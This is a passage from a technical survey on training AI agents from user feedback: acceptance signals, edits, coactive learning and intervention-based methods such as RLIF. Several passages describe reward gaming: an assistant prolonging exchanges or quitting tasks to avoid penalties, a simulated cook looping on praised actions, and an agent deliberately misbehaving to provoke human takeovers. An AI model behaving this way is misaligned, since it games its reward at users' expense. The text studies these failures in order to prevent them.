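Cursor's 25% is an illustration, and Jain doesn't derive it from a measured burden on the user. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, had earlier tried to base the reward on time. An accepted suggestion of L characters earned (1 − α)L − β and an ignored one −αL − β, where α is the time it takes to read a character and β the time it takes to move the eyes, both as fractions of the time it takes to write a character. In the notation above, a + b is L, so the threshold for a single decision is α + β/L. With their initial estimates (α = 40/521 and β = 60/521), a five-letter completion is worth showing once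 its chance of acceptance reaches about 10%.

However, silence can be worth more than 0 if the agent can make a better suggestion after the next letter. A user who has typed "th" may want "this" or "they", and the next letter will show which. Chitnis and colleagues calculated when an agent that accounts for later rewards would wait in this example while one that accounts for only the next reward would make a suggestion. With their β, this happens only if the reading cost α is between about 0.30 and 0.44, several times their estimate of 0.08. Even at the α that produced the most disagreement, the two kinds of agent chose differently in only about 2% of situations in a 500-word vocabulary.

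The experiments supported this. On a simulated user who never mistyped and accepted every correct suggestion, the best learned policy had an average return of 9.37 ± 0.17. A rule that showed the top completion whenever the language model gave it more than a 30% probability had an average return of 9.27 ± 0.18, a difference within the margin of error. Cursor's result is compatible with this, because the learned policy could only choose whether to show another model's completions, whereas Cursor's training can change the completions themselves, and real users are less predictable than the simulated one.

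Chitnis and colleagues then timed nine people typing 42 sentences with and without suggestions. A wrong suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 50 milliseconds and a correct one by about 9. Longer suggestions didn't add to the delay. When the reward included these delays, the best threshold fell to 0, so the agent should always suggest something. But earlier research had found that people dislike constant suggestions. Suggestions evidently bother people for reasons besides lost time, so a designer who measured only typing speed would set the penalty too low.

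### An open reproduction

RLinf, an open-source reinforcement learning project, rebuilt Cursor's process around Continue, a freely available coding assistant. In RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025), the assistant reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab and a rejection when the user makes another edit or does nothing for 10 seconds. Some popular training algorithms compare several answers to the same request, but a live user sees only one, so RLinf used a version of Proximal Policy Optimization that doesn't need such comparisons.

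The team didn't have enough real users to test this, so they had a language model score the completions from 0 to 10. After training on about 3,000 Python examples, a small model's average score on 1,000 other examples rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above the 6.5 of a model about 20 times larger without this training. The experiment shows that the software works and that a small model can learn to write completions that another model scores more highly. It doesn't test Cursor's claim about users, and part of the gain may reflect quirks in how the language model scores completions.

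### What a rejection means

RLinf's 10-second rule treats a developer who read the suggestion and disliked it the same as one who was looking at another window. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates these cases by assuming that a positive response, such as copying an answer, requires the user both to like the answer and to act on it. A user who doesn't respond may therefore still have liked the answer. Suppose one developer reads half the suggestions and accepts 60% of those, while another reads all of them and accepts 30%. Both have a 30% acceptance rate in the log, but the first needs better-timed suggestions and the second needs better code.

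Timing alone can greatly change how often people accept suggestions. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) followed nine developers through three phases. When suggestions appeared after every keystroke, the developers accepted 4.9% of them. They accepted 15.4% with a fixed delay of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and 18.6% with a delay that adapted to their recent responses. Rejections within 0.3 seconds, too fast for anyone to have read the suggestion, fell from 8.7% of all rejections to 0.36%.

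But those instant rejections explain little of the improvement. Leaving them out of the first phase would raise its acceptance rate only from 4.9% to 5.3%. Many of the other rejected suggestions may also have come at a bad moment, but the delay also let developers type more, which gave the model more context. The phases ran one after another, so the developers' work or habits may have changed between them. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) also found that accepted suggestions tended to come after a longer gap since the last one, which fits the timing explanation but doesn't prove it.

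A single penalty for every rejection doesn't distinguish these cases. A reward of −0.25 for a correct suggestion at a bad moment usefully makes the agent less likely to interrupt in that situation, but it also makes the agent less likely to write that correct code. Developers can at least record the user's response in more detail. De Moor and colleagues count both ignored and dismissed suggestions as negative examples for their filters, but they track explicit cancellations, such as pressing Escape, as a separate sign of annoyance. Developers could similarly use instant rejections to train only the agent's timing.

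Users sometimes reject a suggestion even when it is exactly right, because they have already started typing the same words. The finished text would reveal this. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent's code completion model on what developers eventually wrote, whether or not they had accepted its suggestion. Over five months, the acceptance rate among the company's own developers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of code that the model wrote also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the higher acceptance rate didn't come only from withholding weaker suggestions. The training data also included cases where the model should suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, one such case for every ten with code worked best, and too many made the model reluctant to suggest anything.

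## Corrections that supply a better alternative

An edited draft may still be far from perfect. A user in a hurry may fix the meeting time but leave a clumsy opening line alone. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) analyzed what an agent can learn from such partial improvements. In each round of coactive learning, the agent sees a situation s and proposes y, and the user returns a somewhat better version ȳ. The agent never observes the utility u of either version, or the best possible version y\*. The dueling bandits problem is similar, except that the agent chooses both of the options being compared.

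The theory rates a correction by how much of the possible improvement it achieves. Feedback is α-informative when

u(s, ȳ) − u(s, y) ≥ α[u(s, y\*) − u(s, y)] − ξ

Here α is a share above 0 and at most 1, and the slack ξ (never negative) is the amount by which a correction falls short of that share. Suppose the best reply would save the user six minutes, the draft saves four and the edited version saves five. The edit recovers one of the two missing minutes, so it satisfies the condition with α = 0.5 and no slack. With the same α, the slack is 0.5 if the edited version saves only four and a half minutes, and 2 if the edit makes the reply worse, so that it saves three. Sending the draft unchanged has a slack of 1, because the user passed up an improvement. Any response fits the condition if the slack is large enough, so the theory is useful only when the slack is usually small.

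### The preference perceptron

Shivaswamy and Joachims' basic algorithm, the preference perceptron, describes each draft by a list of numbers called features, φ(s, y). It assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of these features, w\* · φ(s, y), with weights w\* that the agent doesn't know. The agent keeps its own weights w, which start at 0, and proposes the draft with the highest w · φ(s, y). When the user returns ȳ, the agent updates its weights:

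w ← w + φ(s, ȳ) − φ(s, y)

Suppose the e-mail assistant scores drafts for brevity and warmth, and the user's true weights are 0.6 and 0.8. At first all drafts tie, and the assistant happens to propose a curt one with features (0.8, 0.2). The user adds a friendly line, which changes the features to (0.6, 0.7). The difference, (−0.2, 0.5), becomes the assistant's weights.

For the next e-mail, the assistant can write a curt draft (0.8, 0.2), a balanced one (0.6, 0.6) or an effusive one (0.1, 0.9). Its weights give them scores of −0.06, 0.18 and 0.43, so it proposes the effusive draft. The user's utilities are 0.64, 0.84 and 0.78, so the assistant has overshot, but the effusive draft is still better than another curt one. The user trims the effusive draft until it matches the balanced one. This adds (0.5, −0.3) to the weights, making them (0.3, 0.2), and changes the scores to 0.28, 0.30 and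 0.21. The assistant would now propose the balanced draft, which the user prefers, although it still weights brevity too heavily.

The algorithm doesn't need the value of α or a measure of how much each edit improved the draft. If the user changes nothing, the difference is 0 and the weights stay the same.

### How fast regret falls

Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that the average regret over T rounds is at most

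2R‖w\*‖/(α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σₜ ξₜ

where R is the greatest length that a list of features can have, ‖w\*‖ is the length of the true weights, and the second term adds up the slack. If R and ‖w\*‖ are both 1, α is 0.5 and there is no slack, the limit is 4/√T. That gives 0.4 after 100 corrections and 0.04 after 10,000, and halving the limit always takes four times as many. Utilities in this example can range from −1 to 1, so the guarantee after 100 corrections is still loose.

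The proof follows the agent's weights and has four steps:

1. The agent proposed the draft that its weights scored highest, so the user's version can't score higher under those weights. The update therefore never points in the direction of the current weights, and their squared length grows by at most (2R)² per round. After T rounds, their length is at most 2R√T.
2. Each update adds the correction's gain in utility to w · w\*. In the example, the two edits gained 0.28 and 0.06, and (0.3, 0.2) · (0.6, 0.8) is 0.34.
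3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w · w\* can't exceed the product of the two lengths. The gains from all T corrections therefore add up to at most 2R√T‖w\*‖.
4. Since feedback is α-informative, the total gain is at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack. Rearranging this and dividing by αT gives the limit.

Users can't keep making large improvements to the replies of an agent that learns from each correction. However, the first step requires the agent to consider every possible reply, including the one the user writes. A language model that samples a few drafts and picks the best doesn't do this, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to it.

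Shivaswamy and Joachims showed that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. In their example, each situation has its own feature and only two possible replies. Whichever reply the algorithm proposes, the true weights favour the other one by 2/√T. The user always returns the best reply, but nothing the algorithm learns in one situation helps it in the next. The average regret is therefore 2/√T, which equals the upper limit when α, R and ‖w\*‖ are all 1.

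This problem needs as many features as there are rounds. According to *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026), the total regret of earlier methods grows only with log T if the user always chooses the best option. These methods use each choice to rule out weights that contradict it. If the user chooses a worse option, they can rule out the true weights, whereas the perceptron only takes one step in the wrong direction.

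Updating less often slows learning. If the agent updates its weights only every k rounds, the first term of the limit grows by a factor of √k. After 10,000 e-mails, an assistant that updates every 25 e-mails has a limit of 0.2, compared with 0.04 for one that updates after every e-mail. It needs 250,000 e-mails to reach 0.04.

### Whether corrections are improvements

To check whether people's responses are improvements, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 undergraduates who had each answered 10 questions using Google's search engine. The researchers inferred corrected rankings from the students' clicks, taking the first list of results for each question and moving everything the student clicked to the top. Five assessors had ranked the results by relevance, so the researchers could score the original and corrected lists.

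The ranking inferred from students' clicks was better than Google's on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. On most of the rest, the two rankings were identical because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. Clicks also gave accurate corrections when students saw Google's top ten in reverse order or with the first two results swapped. This is good evidence that corrections inferred from clicks are usually improvements, but the study was small, and it is easier to make a mistake when rewriting a paragraph than when clicking a link.

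Simulated users made it possible to test the effect of α. On a web-search dataset, regret was lower when users made the full possible improvement than when they had to make at least a tenth of it, but the gap was much smaller than the factor of ten in the formula. This may be because users often make more than the required tenth. When the simulated users followed relevance ratings that no weighted sum could match exactly, regret levelled off above zero, as expected from the slack term.

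### Learning from edited drafts

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a user's preferences in words, because a few numerical weights can't describe how someone writes. Its framework, PRELUDE, measures the size of an edit by the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the agent's draft into the user's version. After a large edit, the paper's algorithm, CIPHER, prompts a language model to describe a preference that would explain the change, and stores the description with the situation. For a new e-mail, CIPHER retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past situations and adds them to the prompt. The language model's own weights don't change, and the user can read and correct what the agent has inferred.

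GPT-4 simulated the user in the main experiment, with hidden preferences that depended on the document. For example, e-mails about personal problems were to be informal and short, and reports to superiors structured and respectful. Over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for e-mails, compared with an agent that learned nothing. The stored situations helped, because an agent that kept revising a single preference for all documents needed 20% more editing on summaries than the agent that learned nothing. In a small check, three people edited summaries to match a stated preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% for an agent that knew the preference.

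Edit distance is an imperfect measure of regret. Correcting a meeting time in a draft email from "ten" to "two" replaces only one word but may prevent a missed meeting. An agent that minimises edit distance would give priority to the sign-off, because rewriting it replaces more words, even though the change may hardly matter.

Developers can use the same edit in other ways. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares training the model to imitate the user's version, training it to prefer that version to the draft, and training it to reduce the edit distance between the two. In the paper's analysis, the best choice depends partly on how thorough the edits are.

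### Partial fixes and matters of taste

Suppose a user fixes only the first error in each draft. If a draft has five equally serious errors, α is 0.2, and the regret limit after 10,000 rounds rises from 0.04 to 0.1. The agent can still learn, because once it stops making the first error, the user will fix the next one. But if the user always fixes wrong times and never fixes the tone, the agent stops learning once the times are right. The user then sends every draft unchanged, and all the remaining regret counts as slack.

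Partial edits are a bigger problem for imitation, because the agent copies a version that still contains the errors the user didn't fix. Misra and colleagues tested this with a language model as the user. A thorough user edited a text for all of its preferences, while a weak user edited for a random few. Each agent trained on edits from one of these users and was then tested on writing for the thorough user. On summaries, the thorough user's edits to the untrained agent's drafts amounted to about 0.95 of the draft's length. Imitating thorough edits lowered this to 0.54, but imitating partial edits only lowered it to 0.93.

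Training on comparisons requires only that the edited version be better than the draft, as in coactive learning. On summaries, it lowered the cost to 0.83 with partial edits, but the cost rose to 1.08 with thorough edits. On e-mails, comparisons gave a cost of 0.34 with either user, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 for imitation. Combining the two objectives gave far better results on summaries (0.21 and 0.36) but did no better than comparisons alone on e-mails. Each figure is the average of only three runs, which in some cases varied widely, and no real users took part.

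Edits for taste are useful if the agent serves one person, because that person's taste is part of the utility it should learn. They cause problems when an agent learns from many people at once. If one user adds warmth and another removes it, no single set of weights can satisfy both, and more data won't remove the slack.

People's edits may also reflect only part of their taste. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit a language model's drafts for tasks where personal style mattered to them. Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own unaided writing, but the results were still closer in style to the model's text. Participants often thought the edited text represented their style anyway. An agent that imitated the edited text would mostly be copying its own style. An algorithm that learns from the difference between the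 draft and the edited text should do better, because that difference would still point towards the user's style.

Other edits apply to only one occasion. A user who moves a meeting to two o'clock because of a dentist's appointment doesn't want every meeting at two. In *Learning What to Keep*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a system called SkillGrain to split a user's comments into separate rules and decide which to keep for later requests. On five writing tasks, SkillGrain scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher on average than the strongest competing method, depending on the underlying model. Prompting an untrained model to sort the comments the same way didn't reliably help. The comments were simulated. Inferring a rule from an edit made without any comment is probably harder than extracting one from a comment.

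### Edits that make the work or the agent worse

A harmful edit moves the weights in the wrong direction. Suppose that in one round out of ten, the user's edit lowers a draft's utility by 0.1, when the best edit would have raised it by 0.2. With α = 0.5, each of these edits has a slack of 0.2, and together they add 0.04 to the regret limit however long training continues. Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved a version of the theorem in which corrections need to help only on average, so random slips do less damage than this suggests. Habitual mistakes don't cancel out, so if the user regularly deletes a necessary warning, the agent will learn to leave it out.

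Some edits improve the work but teach the agent something harmful. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed edits to medical notes that software drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients. From 30,000 visits, they estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain an addition that the software's inputs don't support. The addition may be correct, since the clinician may know about a test result or an unrecorded conversation. But a model that learns to produce such additions has to make them up. The e-mail assistant would face the same problem if users often added appointments that weren't in the calendar it could see.

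Since real clinical edits are confidential, Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 edit drafts of hospital summaries to match what clinicians had written about the same patients. They trained three small language models to imitate the edited versions. The models' summaries covered more of what the clinicians had included, but the three models' average scores for factual accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 2.32 to 2.14, 3.39 to 1.94 and 2.92 to 1.95.

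Undoing the unsupported edits before training kept much of the improvement and largely preserved accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries of 10 hospital stays. In 8 cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. When the unsupported edits were undone before training, they preferred the untrained model's summary on this measure in only 1 case.

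The filter depends on another language model to classify the edits. In one check, the model agreed with clinicians on whether the records supported an edit in 78% of cases. It agreed with experts on whether an edit reflected personal taste in only 13 of 25 cases, and the experts were unanimous in 16. Real edits may differ from the simulated ones. All six researchers have ties to Abridge AI, a company that makes medical note-taking software.

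### Combining corrections with another reward

A second source of reward can make up for some bad corrections. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses a proxy reward, which is a programmer's rough description of the task. For an e-mail assistant, this might be a point whenever a colleague confirms a time. The paper's method, ICoPro, also shows a person short recordings of the agent at work, and the person can pick out a poor action and name a better one.

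As in Q-learning, the agent keeps a reward estimate Q(s, a) for each action. After each batch of corrections, it first trains to reduce the loss

maxₐ[Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, c)

where c is the action the person named, and m(a) is 0 for c and a fixed margin for every other action. If the agent's own action has an estimate of 5, the named action has 4 and the margin is 1, the loss is 2. It reaches 0 when the named action leads by at least 1. The agent then trains on the proxy reward and the corrections together, which carries the effect of a correction over to related situations. In this phase it also imitates a recent version of itself in situations that nobody has corrected, which keeps the policy from changing too abruptly.

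The main experiments used simulated people, who corrected at most 1% of the agent's actions. In the Atari game Boxing, with the smaller of two correction budgets, an agent with only the proxy reward scored 2 points and an agent with only corrections scored 18. ICoPro scored 61, close to the 66 of the program that supplied the corrections. But in Hero, with the same budget, ICoPro scored about 17,900, less than the 19,400 of the agent with only the proxy reward. In tests on three environments, ICoPro still worked well when less than a quarter of the corrections were random. When half were random, it could outperform the source of the corrections.

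Jiang and colleagues also tried the method with 500 corrections from real people. In the game Pong, the agent scored 7.83, compared with −11.26 for an agent that only imitated the corrections. In a driving simulator, it crashed in 22% of runs instead of 41%, which is still poor driving. Jiang and colleagues expect combining corrections with a proxy reward to help because the two are probably wrong in different situations. If both favour the same mistake, the agent cannot discover it.

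### What happened before the correction

When a person takes over during a task, the timing of the intervention is also informative. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026), working with Tesca Fitzgerald, studied 876 interventions by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Each intervention supplies two kinds of comparison. The movement the person demonstrates should be better than what the robot was about to do. And if the person stepped in because the robot was doing steadily worse, each moment before the intervention should be better than the next. A neural network then learns values that fit these comparisons.

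Wang couldn't observe people's true values, so the study tested whether the learned values could identify the robot's intended target and predict how soon the person would step in. In the trials that Wang used to choose the model settings, comparisons from after the intervention were best for identifying the target, with an error of 0.07 on a scale where 0 is perfect. Comparisons from before the intervention had an error of 0.16. They were better for predicting the timing, with an average error of 0.94 seconds instead of 1.18. A model that used both did well on both tests, but it wasn't significantly better than the stronger single source on either. The combined model worked about as well on people whose corrections weren't in the training data.

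Training also used the true target positions, so the corrections alone didn't produce this accuracy. Wang didn't use the learned values to control a robot, so it's unclear whether they would reduce interventions. The assumption of a steady decline is doubtful when people notice problems late. If a user takes over an e-mail thread after the assistant's third message because of a mistake in the first, the assistant would learn that things were worst after the third, even if that message had begun to repair the damage.

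## Corrections as negative reward

A safety driver sees that a self-driving car is about to hit the lorry ahead and slams on the brakes. This prevents the crash, but it is a poor example of driving. A car that imitated the driver would learn to race up to lorries and brake hard instead of slowing down earlier. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use a case like this in *RLIF* to argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to fix it well. Their method, reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, gives the agent a negative reward for an action that makes a person take over, so the person's own actions don't have to be good.

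### Imitating the correction

The more familiar approach is to copy what the person did. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains an agent on recordings of an expert. Small errors take the agent into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes further errors. The agent's regret can grow with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long can bring a hundred times the regret. An algorithm called DAgger reduces that hundredfold increase to tenfold. It lets the partly trained agent act, records what an expert would do in the situations the agent reaches, and retrains the agent on all the data collected.

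*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why DAgger works badly with human experts. At each moment, DAgger randomly selects whether the expert's action or the agent's controls the car. In the paper's driving experiment, the expert's chance of being selected fell from 85% in the first round of training to 44% by the fifth. Drivers need to see the effect of their steering, and a wheel that works only some of the time feels as if it lags. They may overcorrect, and the agent then learns the overcorrections.

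In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person takes control when the situation looks unsafe and decides when to hand it back. The method adds only the person's actions during these takeovers to the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a two-lane road with stationary cars to steer around. Each method started with 10,000 expert actions and added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, cars trained with HG-DAgger learned faster than those trained with DAgger to stay on the road and avoid collisions. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect this happened because the expert had control less often and steered worse. They say HG-DAgger is unsuitable where people can't spot danger and react quickly.

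HG-DAgger treats everything the person does during a takeover as correct. It also learns nothing from the agent's own actions, including the one that made the person step in.

### How RLIF works

RLIF keeps the takeovers but changes what the agent learns from them:

1. The agent acts while a person watches. The person can take over at any time, control the task for a few steps and hand it back.
2. If the person takes over at step t, the agent's action at step t − 1 gets a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0.
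3. All the steps go into one store of data, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on it. The algorithm has to be off-policy, because the store mixes actions from older versions of the agent with the person's.

The penalty reaches earlier actions through the agent's value estimates. As in Q-learning, the agent updates each estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the car's last action before the driver brakes has a value of −1. If the car was by then too close to do anything else, every action open to it was worth −1, so the action that brought it there is worth 0.9 × −1 = −0.9. The action before that is worth −0.81. A penalty two steps in the future therefore counts as −0.81 now.

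The max in the formula limits how far back the penalty spreads. If the car could still have changed lanes at the last moment, that option has a value of 0, so driving up close to the lorry carries no penalty. The agent therefore learns to change the last action that could have prevented the intervention, which it would never learn by imitating the braking. Luo and colleagues set γ to 0.99 in their experiments. Their robot arm acted ten times a second, so a penalty five seconds away counted as −0.61.

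### What RLIF achieved

In the simulated tests, Luo and colleagues used two programs as the supervisor. An expert of adjustable skill supplied the corrective actions. A separate value function determined when to step in, and usually triggered a correction when the expert's action scored clearly higher than the agent's. The tasks were making a robot hop, making a robot walk and turning a pen with a robotic hand. On the first two, 100 is the score of a reference expert, and on the third the score is the percentage of successes.

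| Task | Expert's level | RLIF, interventions timed by value | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Hopper | 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Walker | 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Walker | 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Pen | 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Pen | 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 |

RLIF far outperformed its weak teachers when interventions were well timed. HG-DAgger scored lower when its teacher was less skilled. On the hopper task, behavioural cloning without corrections scored 65, so imitating the 15% expert's corrections seems to have made the agent worse.

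On the walker, most of the information came from the timing of the interventions. RLIF with a 20% expert scored 103 with well-timed interventions and 19 with random ones. However, the program that chose when to intervene was much better at judging actions than the expert was at walking, because its value function came from data generated by a 110% expert. When Luo and colleagues used a value function based on a 60% expert instead, the score fell from 103 to 67, and with one based on a 10% expert it fell to 34. A supervisor who can't tell good actions from bad ones therefore can't train a good agent this way, whatever method is used to turn interventions into reward.

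Random interventions still gave 75 or more on the hopper, so timing doesn't explain everything. The starting data may have helped. RLIF began with 50 recorded expert runs on that task, all labelled 0, so actions like those in the recordings started without a penalty.

The imitation method HG-DAgger scored higher than RLIF in one case. With the 110% expert on the walker, HG-DAgger reached 112.7 ± 2.5 when the expert took over at random and controlled 85% of the steps, while RLIF reached 109.0 ± 5.3 with well-timed interventions. The margins of error overlap, but the result is plausible because copying works well when the teacher is excellent and demonstrates most of the task.

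Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm, which started from five imperfect demonstrations. After about 20 minutes of training, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate. A programmer would struggle to write a reward for unfolding the cloth, but the operator only had to recognise when the arm was doing badly.

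### A limit on how far the agent falls short

Luo and colleagues proved a limit on the gap between the best policy π\* and the policy π̃ that RLIF learns. With V for a policy's expected discounted return under the true reward, which the agent never sees, the limit is

V(π\*) − V(π̃) ≤ min{V(π\*) − V(π_ref), V(π\*) − V(π_exp)} + δε/(1 − γ)

π_exp is the policy the person follows when acting, and π_ref is the policy the person judges the agent against. The person tolerates an action unless it is worse than their own by more than δ, and ε measures how often the agent's choices differ from those of the two policies. For DAgger, the limit is V(π\*) − V(π_exp) + δε/(1 − γ), because an imitator can use only the person's actions.

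Suppose the best driving is worth 10, the driver's own driving 8, and the standard the driver judges by 9. If δ is 0.2, ε is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the last term is 1. RLIF's limit is then 1 + 1 = 2, and DAgger's is 2 + 1 = 3. RLIF's limit is lower by 1 because the driver's standard is worth 1 more than their own driving.

Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. Comparing the two methods' upper limits doesn't establish this for any particular task, since either method may do better than its limit. They do give a simple example, with one situation and two actions, in which both methods exactly match their limits.

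The proof also requires that the person step in with probability β, which is more than 0.5, when the agent's action is worse than theirs by more than δ, and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Good actions then receive fewer penalties on average, even if the person sometimes misses a mistake or interrupts for no reason. At β = 0.5, good and bad actions would be equally likely to be penalized. The proof also requires that the person would not step in against their own way of acting.

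### When people step in

Under this assumption, an intervention depends only on the current situation and action. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Q-OIL* with eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, producing about 200,000 steps of data. The researchers used a fully trained agent to rate every situation and action.

People took over from the arm after the situation had stopped improving or had got worse over several steps. The arm's actions were about as good at those moments as at other times. A model based on progress over nine steps predicted 61% of interventions in data not used to train it, compared with 45% for a model based on single actions. But only 17.5% of the interventions predicted by the progress model took place, and 11.4% of those predicted by the single-action model.

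This makes RLIF's reward noisier than the proof allows. If a person loses patience after nine wasted steps, the −1 goes to the ninth, which may have been a reasonable move. The same action in the same situation would get 0 if the arm had just arrived there. Discounting assigns some of the penalty to earlier steps, but the agent can't see how long the person has been waiting unless the designer includes recent history in the state.

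Four people then supervised the training of six methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF failed to learn within the budget of 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. At ten steps a second for 20 minutes, Luo and colleagues' peg task can't have taken much more than 12,000 steps, so a small budget alone doesn't explain the failure. The tasks and supervisors were also different, and a single practised operator may intervene more consistently than a group of participants. When the progress model was used as the simulated supervisor, the six methods ranked in the same order as they did with real people, but with the single-action model they did not.

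In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan have a second agent, instead of the person, decide when the person takes over. This gating agent watches the acting agent and calls for help. The person controls the task for a fixed number of steps, then says whether the call was justified and whether this takeover went better than their previous one. The gating agent learns from the answers to estimate the long-term value of calling and of not calling, and calls when calling has the higher estimate. The acting agent gets a reward of −1 for the step before each takeover and 0 for its other steps, as in RLIF. It doesn't train on the person's actions.

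In a driving simulator, inexperienced students supervised the training through controls with random delays. The trained cars reached their destination in 40% of test runs, compared with 19% for RLIF. People were involved in 7,900 of the 20,000 training steps, whereas RLIF needed someone to watch all of them. The cars also had a higher safety cost per test run than RLIF's (5.8 versus 3.9), perhaps because they drove further before failing. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

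Xue and colleagues also reran RLIF on simulated robots. It averaged 92 on the hopper but only 16 on HalfCheetah, and on the walker its results varied widely between runs with the two stronger experts. Their own method averaged 94 on the hopper, 118 on the walker and 87 on HalfCheetah. In these tests, a program answered the two questions using the task's true reward and value functions, which makes the feedback more reliable than a person's. Xue and colleagues attribute RLIF's weak results to value functions that triggered interventions at poor moments.

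### The sign and size of the penalty

A designer could give +1 for each step without an intervention instead of −1 for each step that causes one. Luo and colleagues use the positive version in their proof and treat the two as equivalent. They are equivalent if the task never ends, because adding 1 to every reward adds 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, which is 10 when γ is 0.9, and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the task can end, the amount added depends on how many steps it takes. With the same γ, it is about 4.1 for five steps and 8.8 for twenty, so the positive version favours policies that take longer to finish.

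The e-mail assistant could run into both problems when it arranges a meeting. Suppose this takes five messages, each with a 10% chance of a correction, and there is no discounting. At −1 per correction, finishing the task earns −0.5 on average and dropping the thread at once earns 0, so the assistant is better off ending the exchange if it can. At +1 per uncorrected message, the five messages earn 4.5 on average, but an exchange of twenty would earn 18. The assistant would then learn to prolong the exchange with extra questions about the room or the agenda.

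A designer can prevent early endings by fixing the length of the task, counting an abandoned thread as a correction, or adding a separate reward for finishing. If finishing adds 1 to the reward and each correction subtracts c, completing the arrangement yields an average reward of 1 − 0.5c, which is better than quitting only if c is less than 2.

The size of the penalty matters once there is another reward to weigh it against. When corrections are the only source of reward, multiplying every penalty by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. With the reward for finishing, a penalty of 3 would make the assistant give up on arrangements that the user wanted, even though it would get most messages right. An agent may therefore receive fewer corrections by doing less work rather than better work. It may even find that doing nothing avoids penalties, although Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants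 would probably have stepped in when they saw no progress.

### Praise, punishment and loops

Like other positive rewards, praise can lead an agent to repeat actions instead of finishing its task. In the experiment with the simulated cook Sophie, most players gave more praise than blame. Suppose a player gives Sophie 0.5 for picking up a spoon and −0.2 for putting it down. Each round trip adds to her total, so an agent that sums its rewards may prefer handling the spoon to baking the cake. At γ = 0.9, repeating the loop forever is worth (0.5 − 0.9 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.7. If putting the cake in the oven would earn 1 and end the game, Sophie does better by repeating the loop. At γ = 0.75, the loop is worth only 0.8, so she should bake the cake.

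Knox and Stone have studied this problem of positive cycles. Their TAMER agent avoids it by not adding up future rewards. But an intervention often comes long after the mistake, so a method that learns from interventions has to take later rewards into account, as RLIF does.

A person's signal can also be relative to what the agent usually does. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe COACH, which James MacGlashan and others published in 2017, as treating people's feedback as an indication of advantage. The advantage of an action is

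A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of following the current policy from situation s. A positive advantage means that the action is better than the agent's usual behaviour there. COACH also allows for the delay before a person reacts.

With this interpretation, praise can fade without misleading the agent. Suppose a trainer praises the first good turns and then stops because the agent makes them every time. An agent that treats praise as reward would learn that good turns have become less valuable. But once the agent always makes good turns, their advantage is 0, which matches the trainer's silence. A designer can use the signal directly as the score Ψ in the policy update from the first section, without summing it over future steps, so the agent can't accumulate praise by repeating a loop.

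### Giving credit for the person's action

An intervention shows the agent both a mistake and an alternative. Peng and colleagues explain why rewarding the person's actions with +1 and the agent's with −1 fails to use both. While the person drives, the agent's proposed action never happens, so the program can't calculate the discounted reward that would have followed it, and only the +1 for the person's actions remains. In a preliminary experiment, the agent learned to misbehave constantly so that people would take control and it would receive that reward. If a person drives for ten steps at +1 each and the discount factor γ is 0.9, provoking the takeover yields a discounted reward of about 6.5, compared with 0 for driving well without help.

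Their method, proxy value propagation, sets the values directly and uses no reward. At each step of a takeover, training pushes Q(s, a) towards +1 for the person's action and towards −1 for the action that the agent would have taken. The loss for one step is

(Q(s, a_person) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_agent) + 1)²

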